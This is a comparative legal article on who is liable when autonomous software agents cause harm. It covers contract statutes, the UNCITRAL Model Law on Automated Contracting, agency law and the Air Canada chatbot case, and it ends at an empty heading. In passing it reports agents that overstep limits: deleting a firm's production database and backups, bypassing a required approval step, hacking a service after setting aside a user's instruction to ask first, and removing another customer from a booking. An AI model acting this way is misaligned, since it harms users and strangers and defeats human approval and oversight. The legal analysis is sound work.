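# Who is liable when an autonomous software agent causes harm: national rules compared

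## The parties, the legal routes and two test incidents

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps itself, without a person approving each one. Liability law determines which person or company pays when such a program causes a loss. Businesses already use software agents to write code, answer customers and order stock. No comprehensive liability regime for them exists yet, according to an article in Solicitors Journal, so courts and legislatures mostly work with older rules written for human representatives and faulty goods. Countries have adapted those rules in different ways. In the European Union, the law is days from changing. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law a directive that makes manufacturers of defective software strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

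### What a software agent does that ordinary software does not

An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares it to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. Machine learning already departs from this pattern. A machine-learning spam filter derives its sorting rules from examples of junk and ordinary mail, so no programmer wrote the rule that caught a particular email.

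Unlike a chatbot, which produces text that a person may or may not act on, a software agent can act itself. In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a working group of more than 20 lawyers and officials identified three features of agents that matter for liability. An agent runs with little or no human intervention between instruction and outcome. It breaks a goal into sub-tasks and tries another way when its first plan fails. It also uses tools, which let it change a database, run code or place an order.

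Most current agents combine a language model, which does the planning, with conventional code, which carries out whatever the model selects. An error can be in either part or in how they were joined, which matters when a claimant has to prove what went wrong.

### The people around it

The IMDA group identified seven kinds of actor around an agent, and its working papers split them further. Five positions are enough to compare national rules. The table divides control among them as the group's working document does, but merges some of its categories.

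| Party | Role | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the AI model or the agent | Training data, safety testing, built-in guardrails | How customers adapt, instruct and use the model |
| Provider | Supplies the agent as a product or service | Choice of tools, standing instructions, approval features | How far the deployer relies on the agent, and the data it feeds in |
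| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own purposes | The task, permissions to read, write or delete, human oversight | Design flaws, outages of other firms' tools |
| Other party to a deal | Contracts with the deployer through the agent | Its own systems and the information it supplies | Anything on the deployer's side |
| Stranger | Suffers harm without having dealt with the deployer | Little beyond where it keeps its files | The whole supply chain |

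One company can have several of these roles. For example, a developer that sells an assistant directly to consumers is also its provider. Here, "deployer" covers private users as well as businesses, although the EU's AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition.

An accident in April 2026 shows how many parties can be involved. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, said that a coding agent had deleted the firm's entire production database and its backups with a single call to its cloud provider. The deletion involved the developer of the model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6), the provider of the agent (Cursor), the deployer (PocketOS) and a separate storage supplier (Railway). The OECD's incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026)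 also reports a 30-hour outage that disrupted PocketOS's customers.

The table has no row for the agent itself because the EU, England, the United States and the Asia-Pacific countries that have addressed the question all treat software as a tool without legal personality. None has adopted the proposals to grant it. A program cannot own property, owe a duty or pay damages, so courts decide which of the people and companies behind it are liable for the harm it caused.

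### Four legal routes

Contract is the first legal route in most commercial disputes. The claimant must prove that a contract exists, what its terms are and that the other side broke it. Where a software agent made the deal, this depends on attribution, which means treating the program's acts as those of a particular person or company. Courts have long attributed a machine's acts to the business behind it. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automated car park, the contract was between the operator and the motorist, and the machine was only the means of making it. A party that wants to escape a bad bargain will often plead mistake. In common law systems, a plea of unilateral mistake, where only one side has erred, requires proof that the other side knew of the error when it contracted, which is difficult when no human on either side was watching.

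With few exceptions, only the parties to a contract can sue or be sued under it, a limit lawyers call privity. Between those parties, contract is the most flexible of the legal routes because they can agree beforehand who bears the risk. The IMDA group gave the example of a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week and which negotiates a right to reverse any purchase within that week. But a supplier with more bargaining power can also use the contract to disclaim nearly all liability. Members of the group worried that each firm in the chain would do this until the end user bore all the risk.

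Agency law and vicarious liability can make one person liable for another's acts. An agent in law is a person or company with authority to act for a principal and to bind that principal. To hold the principal liable, the claimant must prove that the principal granted the authority or gave outsiders reason to believe in it. Vicarious liability typically falls on an employer, and the claimant must prove that an employee committed a wrong closely enough connected with the job. Both doctrines require the agent or employee to be a legal person, which a program is not. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, therefore found vicarious liability hard to apply directly to AI systems. An employer may still be liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work, according to Solicitors Journal's summary of the panel's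 statement.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and that this failure caused damage of a reasonably foreseeable type. The claimant doesn't need a contract with the defendant, so in principle a stranger can sue the deployer, the provider and a developer on another continent.

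The duty of care narrows that reach. Singapore's courts, for example, look for proximity, meaning a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the parties. Members of the IMDA group doubted that a provider has such a relationship with everyone its agent might encounter. Many legal systems also restrict claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Much of what software agents damage has monetary value but is not physical, so this restriction matters more for them than for cars.

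Under product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The claimant can sue the manufacturer and, under many statutes, importers or other suppliers, even without having bought anything from them. Disputes tend to be about whether software is a product and which losses count as damage. The new EU directive expressly treats software as a product. Singapore's rules cover only narrow classes of consumer goods and, as the IMDA group reads them, no losses arising from AI.

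### Why autonomy strains these routes

Foreseeability is the obvious difficulty. One member of the IMDA group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and deployed the fix. Someone had foreseen enough danger to require approval, but had not foreseen that the agent would get around the requirement.

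Surprise alone is a weak defence, however. In negligence, the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but courts generally disregard exactly how it happened. The group gives the example of a firm whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The firm may never have imagined theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial loss.

This argument works well for an agent with a narrow job. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, as an invented case in the IMDA paper shows. A user named Alice tells her assistant to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight, and to ask her before taking any high-impact action. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into it, disrupting the service and exposing other customers' documents, and some of those customers then suffer identity theft. Members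 thought it arguable that hacking was too abnormal an escalation from daily errands for anyone to have foreseen the loss. Others replied that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so the unpredictability is foreseeable. Unless that reply names a type of harm, it implies that whoever releases or uses an agent has foreseen every loss it could ever cause. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a similar incident from Australia. A man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room for him.

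Causation is harder to prove when several suppliers are involved. A wrongful deletion might originate in the model's training, the provider's default permissions, a vague instruction from the deployer, or a combination that none of them could have spotted alone. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) discusses this as the "many hands" problem and points out that agents which delegate work to other agents add more possible defendants. It also raises the more basic obstacle that a victim may not know a software agent was involved, let alone whose it was.

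Agents are also opaque. An expert can inspect an agent's conventional code, but this costs money and the owner must hand the code over. The learned part has no faulty line to find, so the expert has to look at the training data instead, and nobody can say definitively how many examples would have been enough to train a model properly for a given task. Many agents write out their reasoning as they go. In the Alice case, this record showed that the agent had noted her instruction to ask first and had set it aside because she was asleep and the class might fill up. If a court could trust the record, it would help Alice a great deal, because it suggests that a better-worded instruction would not have stopped the agent. But the model generates this reasoning as text, which may not match the process that produced the action.

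Contract law has a similar problem. A court can infer the deployer's intention from the agent's instructions as long as the agent follows them. If the agent departs from them, no human intended the particular act, and little remains to attribute to the deployer except the decision to use the agent.

Commentators disagree about how serious these problems are. Herbosch attributes much of the alarm to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology must need new law. Courts have long handled uncertain causation in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how the patient would have fared under proper treatment, and Herbosch would refine tort law (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) only in specific places. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, made a related point to Axios, saying that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from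 that fact without examining the software. That inference establishes that something went wrong, but not which of four or five companies was responsible. Most of the IMDA group also thought that existing common law could deal with many cases, but they expected claimants to face serious practical difficulties. The group included employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google, who took part in a personal capacity.

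If every party took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm, a negligence claim would fail even with better evidence, and the victim would bear the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Strict liability would close that gap, but it would treat a firm that tested thoroughly the same as one that didn't. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the liability gaps as especially wide for the developers of AI models.

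### Two test incidents

Two invented incidents make the national rules easier to compare.

In incident A, a retailer uses a purchasing agent to restock its shelves. The retailer needs 100 units of a product at 20 euros each, an order worth 2,000 euros. The agent orders 10,000 units, for 200,000 euros. The seller's system accepts the order automatically. The seller wants payment for goods the retailer does not want.

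Something close to this has happened on a small scale at a café in Stockholm. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the start-up Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of the café. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of the company's staff attributed the ordering problems to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, saying that the agent lost track of what it had already bought when old orders dropped out of the window. Even with such a specific diagnosis, a lawyer could blame the model's developer for the limit or Andon Labs for using a model with that limit to manage stock.

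In incident B, a deployer tells an agent to tidy up its cloud storage. The agent deletes files belonging to a consumer and a small firm, neither of which has a contract with the deployer. The consumer pays 3,000 euros to have personal files restored, and the firm loses 80,000 euros.

Reported deletions have mostly hurt the people who chose to use the agent. PocketOS lost its own database, and its customers at least had a contract with PocketOS to rely on. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus when an agent tasked with renumbering pages deleted them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude later recovered the files from Dropbox. The victims in incident B, however, did not choose the agent or agree to any terms of use. One is a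 private individual with a repair bill and the other is a business with a much larger loss, and under some of the rules these differences decide the outcome.

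## Contract statutes: from American electronic agents to the UN model law

About 25 years ago, legislatures in North America adopted rules that let computers conclude contracts without human review and hold the business that uses the computer to the result. The United Nations has since done the same in its model texts. These rules leave the retailer in incident A little room to argue that it never agreed to buy 10,000 units because no human at the company chose that number. They do much less to help a business whose computer gets the order wrong. They also govern only dealings between contracting parties, so the consumer and the small firm in incident B cannot use them.

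### The American uniform act

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for the states to adopt. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the American law firm Proskauer.

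The drafters were mainly concerned with paper requirements. Many laws required a contract to be in writing and signed, and a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study had found more than 2,500 state laws on keeping cancelled cheques alone. The act therefore gives electronic records and signatures the same standing as paper ones and leaves the rest of contract law unchanged. It applies only where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

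Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". This covers far more than AI. The drafters' examples were an online bookshop that confirms orders automatically and a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not legally an agent. The drafters' comments on the act call it a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results, since a tool has no will of its own. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, takes the same view of computer programs.

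The National Conference anticipated something like today's software agents. The act is based on the assumption that a program can perform only within its preset instructions, but the comments mention the possibility of programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and rewriting their own instructions. Courts could then read the definition more widely, which would bring a modern agent within the act and help whoever wants to enforce the contract. Nothing in the comments suggests that greater autonomy should release the business using the program.

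Section 14 defeats the retailer's opening argument. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, for instance when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the purchase. According to the drafters, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so a court need not find that anyone intended the particular deal. States have kept close to this wording, for example in the *Automated Transaction* section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code. The retailer's agent and the seller's system could therefore form a contract, but section 14 leaves its terms to ordinary law and does not establish that they formed one for 10,000 units.

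Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any manner. The drafters count an electronic agent's actions among the acts of the person who uses it. In one of their examples, which is close to incident A, a company's computer is programmed to order goods when it receives stock information within particular parameters. The computer issues a purchase order in the company's name, and the order is attributable to the company. If a business denies sending an order and blames a hacker, the other side can use a security procedure that verified the sender as evidence that the business sent it.

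The program in that example stayed within its parameters. The drafters gave no example of a program that exceeded them. According to one passage in their introduction to the act, machines bind the people who use them whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction, but another passage leaves the question of whose record it is to law outside the act. The retailer would have to argue that an order for a hundred times the stock it needed was not its own act. That would be difficult for a company that chose the agent, gave it access to the ordering system and would have kept the goods if the quantity had been right.

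### Whose mistakes the act forgives

The most generous of the act's rules on errors, in Section 10, protects people who make mistakes when dealing with machines. An individual who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from a website can escape the order if the site offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must notify the business promptly, take reasonable steps to return or destroy whatever arrived, and must not have benefited from it. The last condition is hard to meet when the purchase was information, since a customer who has had access to a report has already benefited from it. The business cannot exclude this right in its terms. The West Virginia Code's *Effect of change or error* section is one state's version of the rule.

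The National Conference justified the rule by how quickly machines act. Two people dealing with each other have a better chance of catching an error before anyone acts on it, whereas an automated seller may have shipped the goods before the customer notices. The drafters also wanted to give businesses a reason to build in safeguards such as a confirmation screen. If a business provides one, the customer can no longer use the rule and has to rely on ordinary law.

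None of this helps the retailer that deployed the electronic agent. The drafters call an error made by the agent itself a "system error", which leaves the deployer with two possibilities.

One is a security procedure that the parties agreed to use for detecting changes or errors. If one side followed it, the other did not, and following it would have exposed the problem, the side that complied can avoid the erroneous record. Machine errors count as well as human ones. Suppose the seller had promised to send back any order above 1,000 units for a member of the retailer's staff to confirm, but the seller's system skipped that step. The retailer could then probably avoid the order. Section 10 covers only errors "in a transmission", but that seems to include a wrong number that arrives exactly as it was sent, as the retailer's agent's did, because the drafters' illustration of an error is a buyer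 who types 1,000 while meaning 100.

Without such a procedure, the retailer has to rely on the general law of mistake. The drafters read the Restatement of Contracts, a summary of American contract law, as letting a party undo a contract for its own mistake if it does not bear the risk of that mistake and the other side had reason to know of it. The retailer may fail on both points. Under the official comments, whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results. And the seller had reason to know of the mistake only if something about the order looked wrong, for example because the retailer had long ordered 100 units at a time.

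### The federal condition

Congress enacted a federal counterpart in 2000, the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* Act (E-SIGN). A state that adopts the uniform act in its approved form may apply it in place of E-SIGN's general rule on validity, so the federal text matters most in New York. E-SIGN's one provision on contracts made by electronic agents bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

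This condition means that someone must establish attribution by other means before E-SIGN removes the objection that a machine took part. The provision includes no test for attribution, and the act preserves people's rights and obligations under other law, apart from requirements that a record be written, signed or on paper. A deployer whose agent ignored its instructions could therefore contest attribution first, and the court would have to turn to agency law or general contract principles. Under the uniform act, the same deployer would have to overcome official comments that treat a tool's actions as those of its user.

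### The same pattern in other countries

The American drafters took one provision from Canada's Uniform Electronic Commerce Act and listed a 1996 model law on electronic commerce among their sources. The model law was written by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which prepares texts that countries can adopt to harmonize their commercial laws. Every Canadian jurisdiction except Quebec adopted the Canadian act, according to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the online legal magazine Slaw. UNCITRAL (2026) lists Australia, China and India in its status table among the countries that have enacted the 1996 model law.

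The 1996 model law attributes an automated message to the person who programmed the sending system, or on whose behalf it was programmed. This suits a computer that places orders by fixed rules, but it fits awkwardly when a deployer rents an agent that another company designed, trained and runs.

The UN Electronic Communications Convention, a treaty, followed in 2005. Under Article 12, as under section 14 of the American act, a contract remains valid even if no human reviewed what an automated system did, whether the system dealt with a person or another system. Article 14, like section 10 of the American act, offers relief to a person who makes an input error, such as a typing mistake in an online order, but not to a business whose system placed a bad order. According to UNCITRAL's official guide to its newest model law (2025), the Convention was in force in 18 states by mid-2024, more than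 30 states had enacted its substantive rules, and more than 90 had enacted the 1996 text.

### The UN Model Law on Automated Contracting

The newest text is the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted on 11 July 2024. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. A model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. This one has ten short articles, so its guide is often the only source for what the drafters meant.

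The Model Law applies to automated systems, meaning computer systems that can act without "necessary" review or intervention by a human being. The drafters included "necessary" so that human supervision alone would not exclude a system from the definition. A system may be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, or non-deterministic, a category that covers AI agents without naming them. UNCITRAL also avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision", because either could imply that software has a will of its own.

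Article 5 repeats the established principle that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Articles 7 and 8 contain the newer material.

Article 7 attributes a system's actions in two steps. Any procedure the parties have agreed on applies first, whether it is in a framework contract between them or in the rules of a platform both have joined. If they agreed on none, Article 7 attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the system's individual operations.

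This rule separates the user of a system from its operator. If the retailer rents its purchasing agent from a provider that runs it on its own servers, the provider operates the system, but the retailer uses it to buy stock, so the order is the retailer's. If the user is buying for somebody else, agency law still applies. Under Article 7(3), a court may not refuse attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, so the retailer cannot disown the order just because of the number.

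Attribution under Article 7 does not settle whether that person has to pay, however, which remains a matter for other law.

### When an unexpected order does not count

Article 8 is the first provision in this line of statutes and model laws written for the deployer whose own system has done something strange. In the text that UNCITRAL adopted, square brackets mark it as optional. The drafters started from the principle that a business bears the risk of the systems it uses in its trade, and then made an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party may not rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

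- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The first condition is objective. A court asks whether the user could reasonably have expected the particular action at the time, considering the type of transaction and the parties' past practice. During the drafting, participants described an unexpected action as one that would have led the user, had they known of it, to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. An order for 10,000 units instead of 100 plainly fits that description. Whether the retailer could have foreseen it is harder to decide. UNCITRAL describes unpredictability as a distinguishing feature of AI systems, so the seller could borrow the argument from negligence law that surprises are foreseeable. That argument is weaker here because the test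 concerns the particular action.

The retailer could still lose because of its own history. The Stockholm café's agent had already ordered too many napkins, so the café could hardly call the next oversized order unforeseeable. The guide also treats information about the system's design and operation as relevant, so a provider's warning that the agent sometimes misjudges quantities would count against the retailer. The drafters noted, however, that a user might not readily understand such information.

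The second condition covers both what the seller actually knew and what a reasonable person in its situation would have known. The reasonable-person test would be a real change in the deployer's favour in common law countries where a plea of one-sided mistake requires actual knowledge. It would matter less in the United States, where reason to know can already be enough.

In incident A, though, the seller's system accepted the order without anyone looking at it. The Model Law has no rule on whose knowledge counts in that case. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which courts would infer a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which it deployed the system, but left the matter to judges. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the knowledge of the programmer behind a deterministic trading system. If a court took that approach to the seller,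 the retailer would probably lose, because the programmer wrote the seller's acceptance software long before this order arrived. If the court instead imagined a sales manager with the retailer's past orders on the screen, the mistake would be obvious. If the retailer were a first-time customer, however, there would be no past orders for comparison, and even the sales manager might see nothing odd.

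If both conditions hold, the seller cannot rely on the order to prove that a contract exists or that it includes the disputed quantity. Article 8 does not substitute the 100 units that the retailer wanted, so the parties may be left with no sale. It also does not assign the burden of proof, which can decide a case when neither side can explain what the software did.

Some participants in the drafting thought Article 8 unnecessary, and possibly harmful if it interfered with basic concepts of national contract law. It is also hard to reconcile with UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same law to a contract however the parties made it. The retailer whose software ordered 10,000 has Article 8 as well as the ordinary law of mistake, which is all it would have had if a clerk had typed the number. It seems odd for a business to gain a defence by removing people from its purchasing. The guide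 justifies the difference on the ground that automation exposes users to more technical problems outside their control. The exception covers programming errors, faulty transmission and interference by third parties, as well as unexpected results from systems that work as designed. This justification is more persuasive for a small firm renting an agent than for a company that built its own.

### What the Model Law leaves out

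The largest omission is liability. Article 7 identifies whose order it was, which the guide describes as ordinarily a preliminary step before a court applies liability rules from elsewhere. Those rules decide whether the retailer owes the price, owes damages for refusing delivery or can escape the contract on the ground of mistake. The working group discussed principles on liability in 2023, but they did not become an article. The remaining provision is Article 10, which prevents a party from excusing a breach of the law solely on the ground that it used an automated system. UNCITRAL intended such a breach to include failure to perform a contract. The drafters had earlier considered requiring the operator to make sure that the system complied with the law, but they dropped the idea once they shifted their focus from operators to contracting parties.

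The Model Law also does not address the relation between user and provider, including any claim the user may have against the provider over the system's design or operation, even though it was written for a world in which businesses use systems run by other companies. If the retailer has to pay the seller, it can recover any of the money only under its contract with the provider or under the general law.

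Getting evidence is a related problem. The drafters considered requiring parties to disclose information about their systems, such as operation logs and malfunction reports, which the retailer would want in a dispute with the provider. Article 9 leaves any such duty to other laws. According to the guide, the information may be inaccessible where a third-party provider is involved and can protect it from disclosure.

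The Model Law covers only the formation and performance of contracts, although UNCITRAL suggests that its concepts may help states with other areas of law.

### Enactments and draft contract terms

The 1 September 2026 status table has no column for the 2024 Model Law, which is only weak evidence that no country has enacted it. Slaw reports that Canada has not adopted any UNCITRAL model law since the first. The Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade, adopted in September 2025, may offer another route into national law for the UN rules. It is intended to help member states take up the newer UN texts, and the Cambridge International Law Journal lists automated contracting among the subjects the law covers. In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL's secretariat described work on compiling the provisions of six electronic commerce texts, including the 2024 Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2026). The UN Information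 Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session* reports that the Commission agreed in July on further work in several areas, including automated contracting.

The Model Law lets businesses agree on most of these points themselves, so they need not wait for legislation. The European Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers that drafts model rules, is working with UNCITRAL on clauses for this purpose. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out a working draft dated 28 May 2026, which the Institute's governing bodies have not yet approved. The terms are for businesses only. Two companies could put them in a framework agreement covering their future trades, or an online marketplace could include them in the terms that all its users accept.

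Under the draft, the parties first decide which systems they may use. They can list particular products, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. In one version of the terms, a firm that uses an unapproved agent bears the consequences and must indemnify the other side for its losses. The parties can also agree that the firm loses the right to plead that the outcome was unexpected.

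The definition of an unexpected outcome comes in three versions. In the first, the agent goes outside the parameters or purposes in the contract, for example by exceeding a cap of 500 units per order. In the second, the agent does something the parties could not reasonably have expected. In the third, the agent departs from the settings or objectives that its own user chose in accordance with the contract. The third version could disadvantage a seller, which may never have seen those settings. A companion clause reduces this problem by making each party promise that its system's settings match the parameters in the contract. The retailer also has a practical reason to set a maximum order size, because a vague objective such as "keep the shelves full" would make a departure difficult to prove.

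By default, the party that uses a system bears the legal effects of the system's actions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer four ways to deal with an unexpected action.

| Option | When the user can escape | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The action meets the contract's definition of an unexpected outcome | Nothing further |
| B | The user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party agrees to release it | Object promptly, so that both sides can review what happened |
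| C | The action meets the contract's definition | Give prompt notice rejecting the action, or accept it by prompt notice |
| D | The action meets the contract's definition | Give prompt notice, or remain bound |

None of the four options requires the seller to have known or suspected anything, which is a large departure from Article 8. Under option A, a seller could accept an ordinary-looking order in good faith and later learn that it had no sale because the retailer's agent had malfunctioned. Option B protects the seller best because the retailer needs the seller's consent, but this leaves the retailer with little more than a right to ask. Option C lets the retailer keep an order it never meant to place, which would be tempting if the market price had since risen. The requirement of prompt notice limits such speculation. However, the draft does not specify what happens under option C if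 the retailer gives no notice, whereas under option D a retailer that gives no notice is bound.

A seller with no agents of its own would gain little from options A, C or D and would take on the risk of its customers' software, though it might accept these options for a higher price. They better suit two firms that both trade through agents, since each would get the same protection when its own system failed.

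## Agency law and company chatbots: the Air Canada and Workday cases

The contract statutes do not help people outside the contract, and E-SIGN requires attribution but gives no test for it. When a human caused the problem, courts can turn to older law. Agency law determines when a business must honour a deal its representative made, and vicarious liability determines when it must pay for a wrong its employee committed. Neither doctrine fits software well, and in the best-known AI cases so far, judges have either avoided both or used agency law to treat a company, rather than its program, as the agent.

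### How a representative binds a business

In law, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Apparent authority protects outsiders by binding the principal when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's own conduct, not just to the agent's assurances.

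DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, discusses two American cases on apparent authority. In *CSX Transportation v Recovery Express* (2006), a man e-mailed a railway company to buy old railcars for scrap, took them away and paid about $116,000 with a cheque that bounced. The railway sued a firm that had given him an e-mail address at its domain, but lost because the address showed only that he had some connection with the firm. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president. In *Kidd v Thomas A. Edison* (1917), a record company sent an agent to hire singers for promotional recitals, with instructions to make their pay depend on the revenue from each recital. The agent hired them on the usual unconditional terms. The court held the company to those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

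A principal ratifies an unauthorised deal by approving it afterwards, or by keeping its benefit, while knowing the material facts. The principal must then honour the deal as if the agent had been authorised from the start.

These rules would matter in incident A if a human clerk had placed the order. A clerk told to buy 100 units has no actual authority to buy 10,000. The seller could still enforce the order if the retailer had put the clerk in charge of purchasing and the quantity did not look absurd for such a business. If the retailer began selling the extra stock after discovering the mistake, it would probably have ratified the purchase.

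Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of employment, even if the employer took every care. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the current American summary of agency law, an agent counts as an employee for this purpose if the principal has the right to decide how the agent does the job. The rule usually doesn't cover independent contractors, or employees on what lawyers call a frolic, such as a delivery driver who takes the van to visit a friend in another town.

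### Why a program does not fit

In its commentary to section 1.04, which defines "person", the Restatement treats a program as only a tool. DeMott compares programs to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. In law, an agent agrees to act under the principal's control and owes the principal loyalty, and a program can do neither.

In contract, this classification is harder on the deployer than agency law would be. The retailer in incident A cannot argue that its program lacked the power to buy so much, because a program treated like a fax machine has no authority to exceed, as a clerk would. DeMott similarly points out that an employer may escape liability for an employee's frolic (a departure from work for the employee's own purposes), but a user has no comparable excuse when a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody anticipated.

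In tort, the deployer benefits because the owner of a faulty machine is not automatically liable for everything it damages. If a human employee had carelessly deleted the files in incident B, and had owed the victims a duty of care, the employer would have to pay however well it had trained and supervised its staff. With a software agent in the same job, the victims have to prove that the deployer itself was negligent. A business can therefore reduce its liability to strangers by automating a task, even if the task becomes no safer.

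In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior proposes closing this gap by treating the software like an employee and holding the person it works for strictly liable, as an employer is. The proposal has merit because the deployer chose to use the agent, profits from its work and is usually better placed than a stranger to buy insurance. Courts could also borrow the scope-of-employment test to limit the liability.

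Vicarious liability is hard to apply to software because it requires a tort by the employee, and a program cannot commit a tort because it owes no duties. A court could ask whether the same act would have been negligent if a person had done it, but software fails in different ways from people. If an agent deleted one customer's folder because its name resembled another's, the case would be easy, since a competent technician would not do that. The comparison is less helpful when an agent sorts a million files in an hour and deletes three by mistake, since no technician could work at that speed.

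It is also unclear who the employer would be. The deployer sets the task, but the provider can change how the agent behaves with an update. And an agent that chooses its own methods looks more like an independent contractor than an employee. If courts treated it as a contractor, deployers would be liable for less as their agents became more autonomous, which would defeat the purpose of the employment analogy.

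### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

When a chatbot misleads a customer, a court can avoid most of these problems by treating the chatbot's words as the company's own. The standard example is a small claims case from Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the discount within days of booking. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

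Moffatt, who had no lawyer, brought *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This nearly reverses agency law, under which companies are often liable for what their representatives tell customers. Calling the chatbot a representative would therefore have done little to help the airline.

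Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, understood Air Canada to be suggesting in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though the airline had not described it that way. Rivers called the submission "remarkable" and held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

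With that settled, Rivers decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. This tort has five elements:

- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The defendant made the statement negligently.
- The claimant reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable because Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another.

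The finding of negligence is the least developed part of the decision. Air Canada provided no information about what sort of chatbot it was, and Rivers did not discuss how it was built or tested. The airline argued that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one page against another. An airline with records of thorough testing might have a better defence, but if a wrong answer is enough to prove carelessness, the standard is close to strict liability.

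Moffatt had claimed 880 dollars. Rivers accepted Moffatt's evidence that the bereavement fare was about 380 dollars each way, because Air Canada had offered no other figure, and added taxes and charges to reach 979.48 dollars for the two flights. Moffatt had paid 650.88 dollars more than that. With interest of 36.14 dollars and 125 dollars in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay 812.02 dollars.

The case is better known than its legal weight justifies. Hedley (2024), in an e-mail to other lawyers with the heading *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". The case also offers little to the victims in incident B, the consumer and the small firm. Courts allow claims for pure economic loss caused by a misleading statement because the claimant relied on it within a relationship that gave rise to a duty. These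 victims had no dealings with the deployer and relied on nothing it told them.

### Google's search summaries

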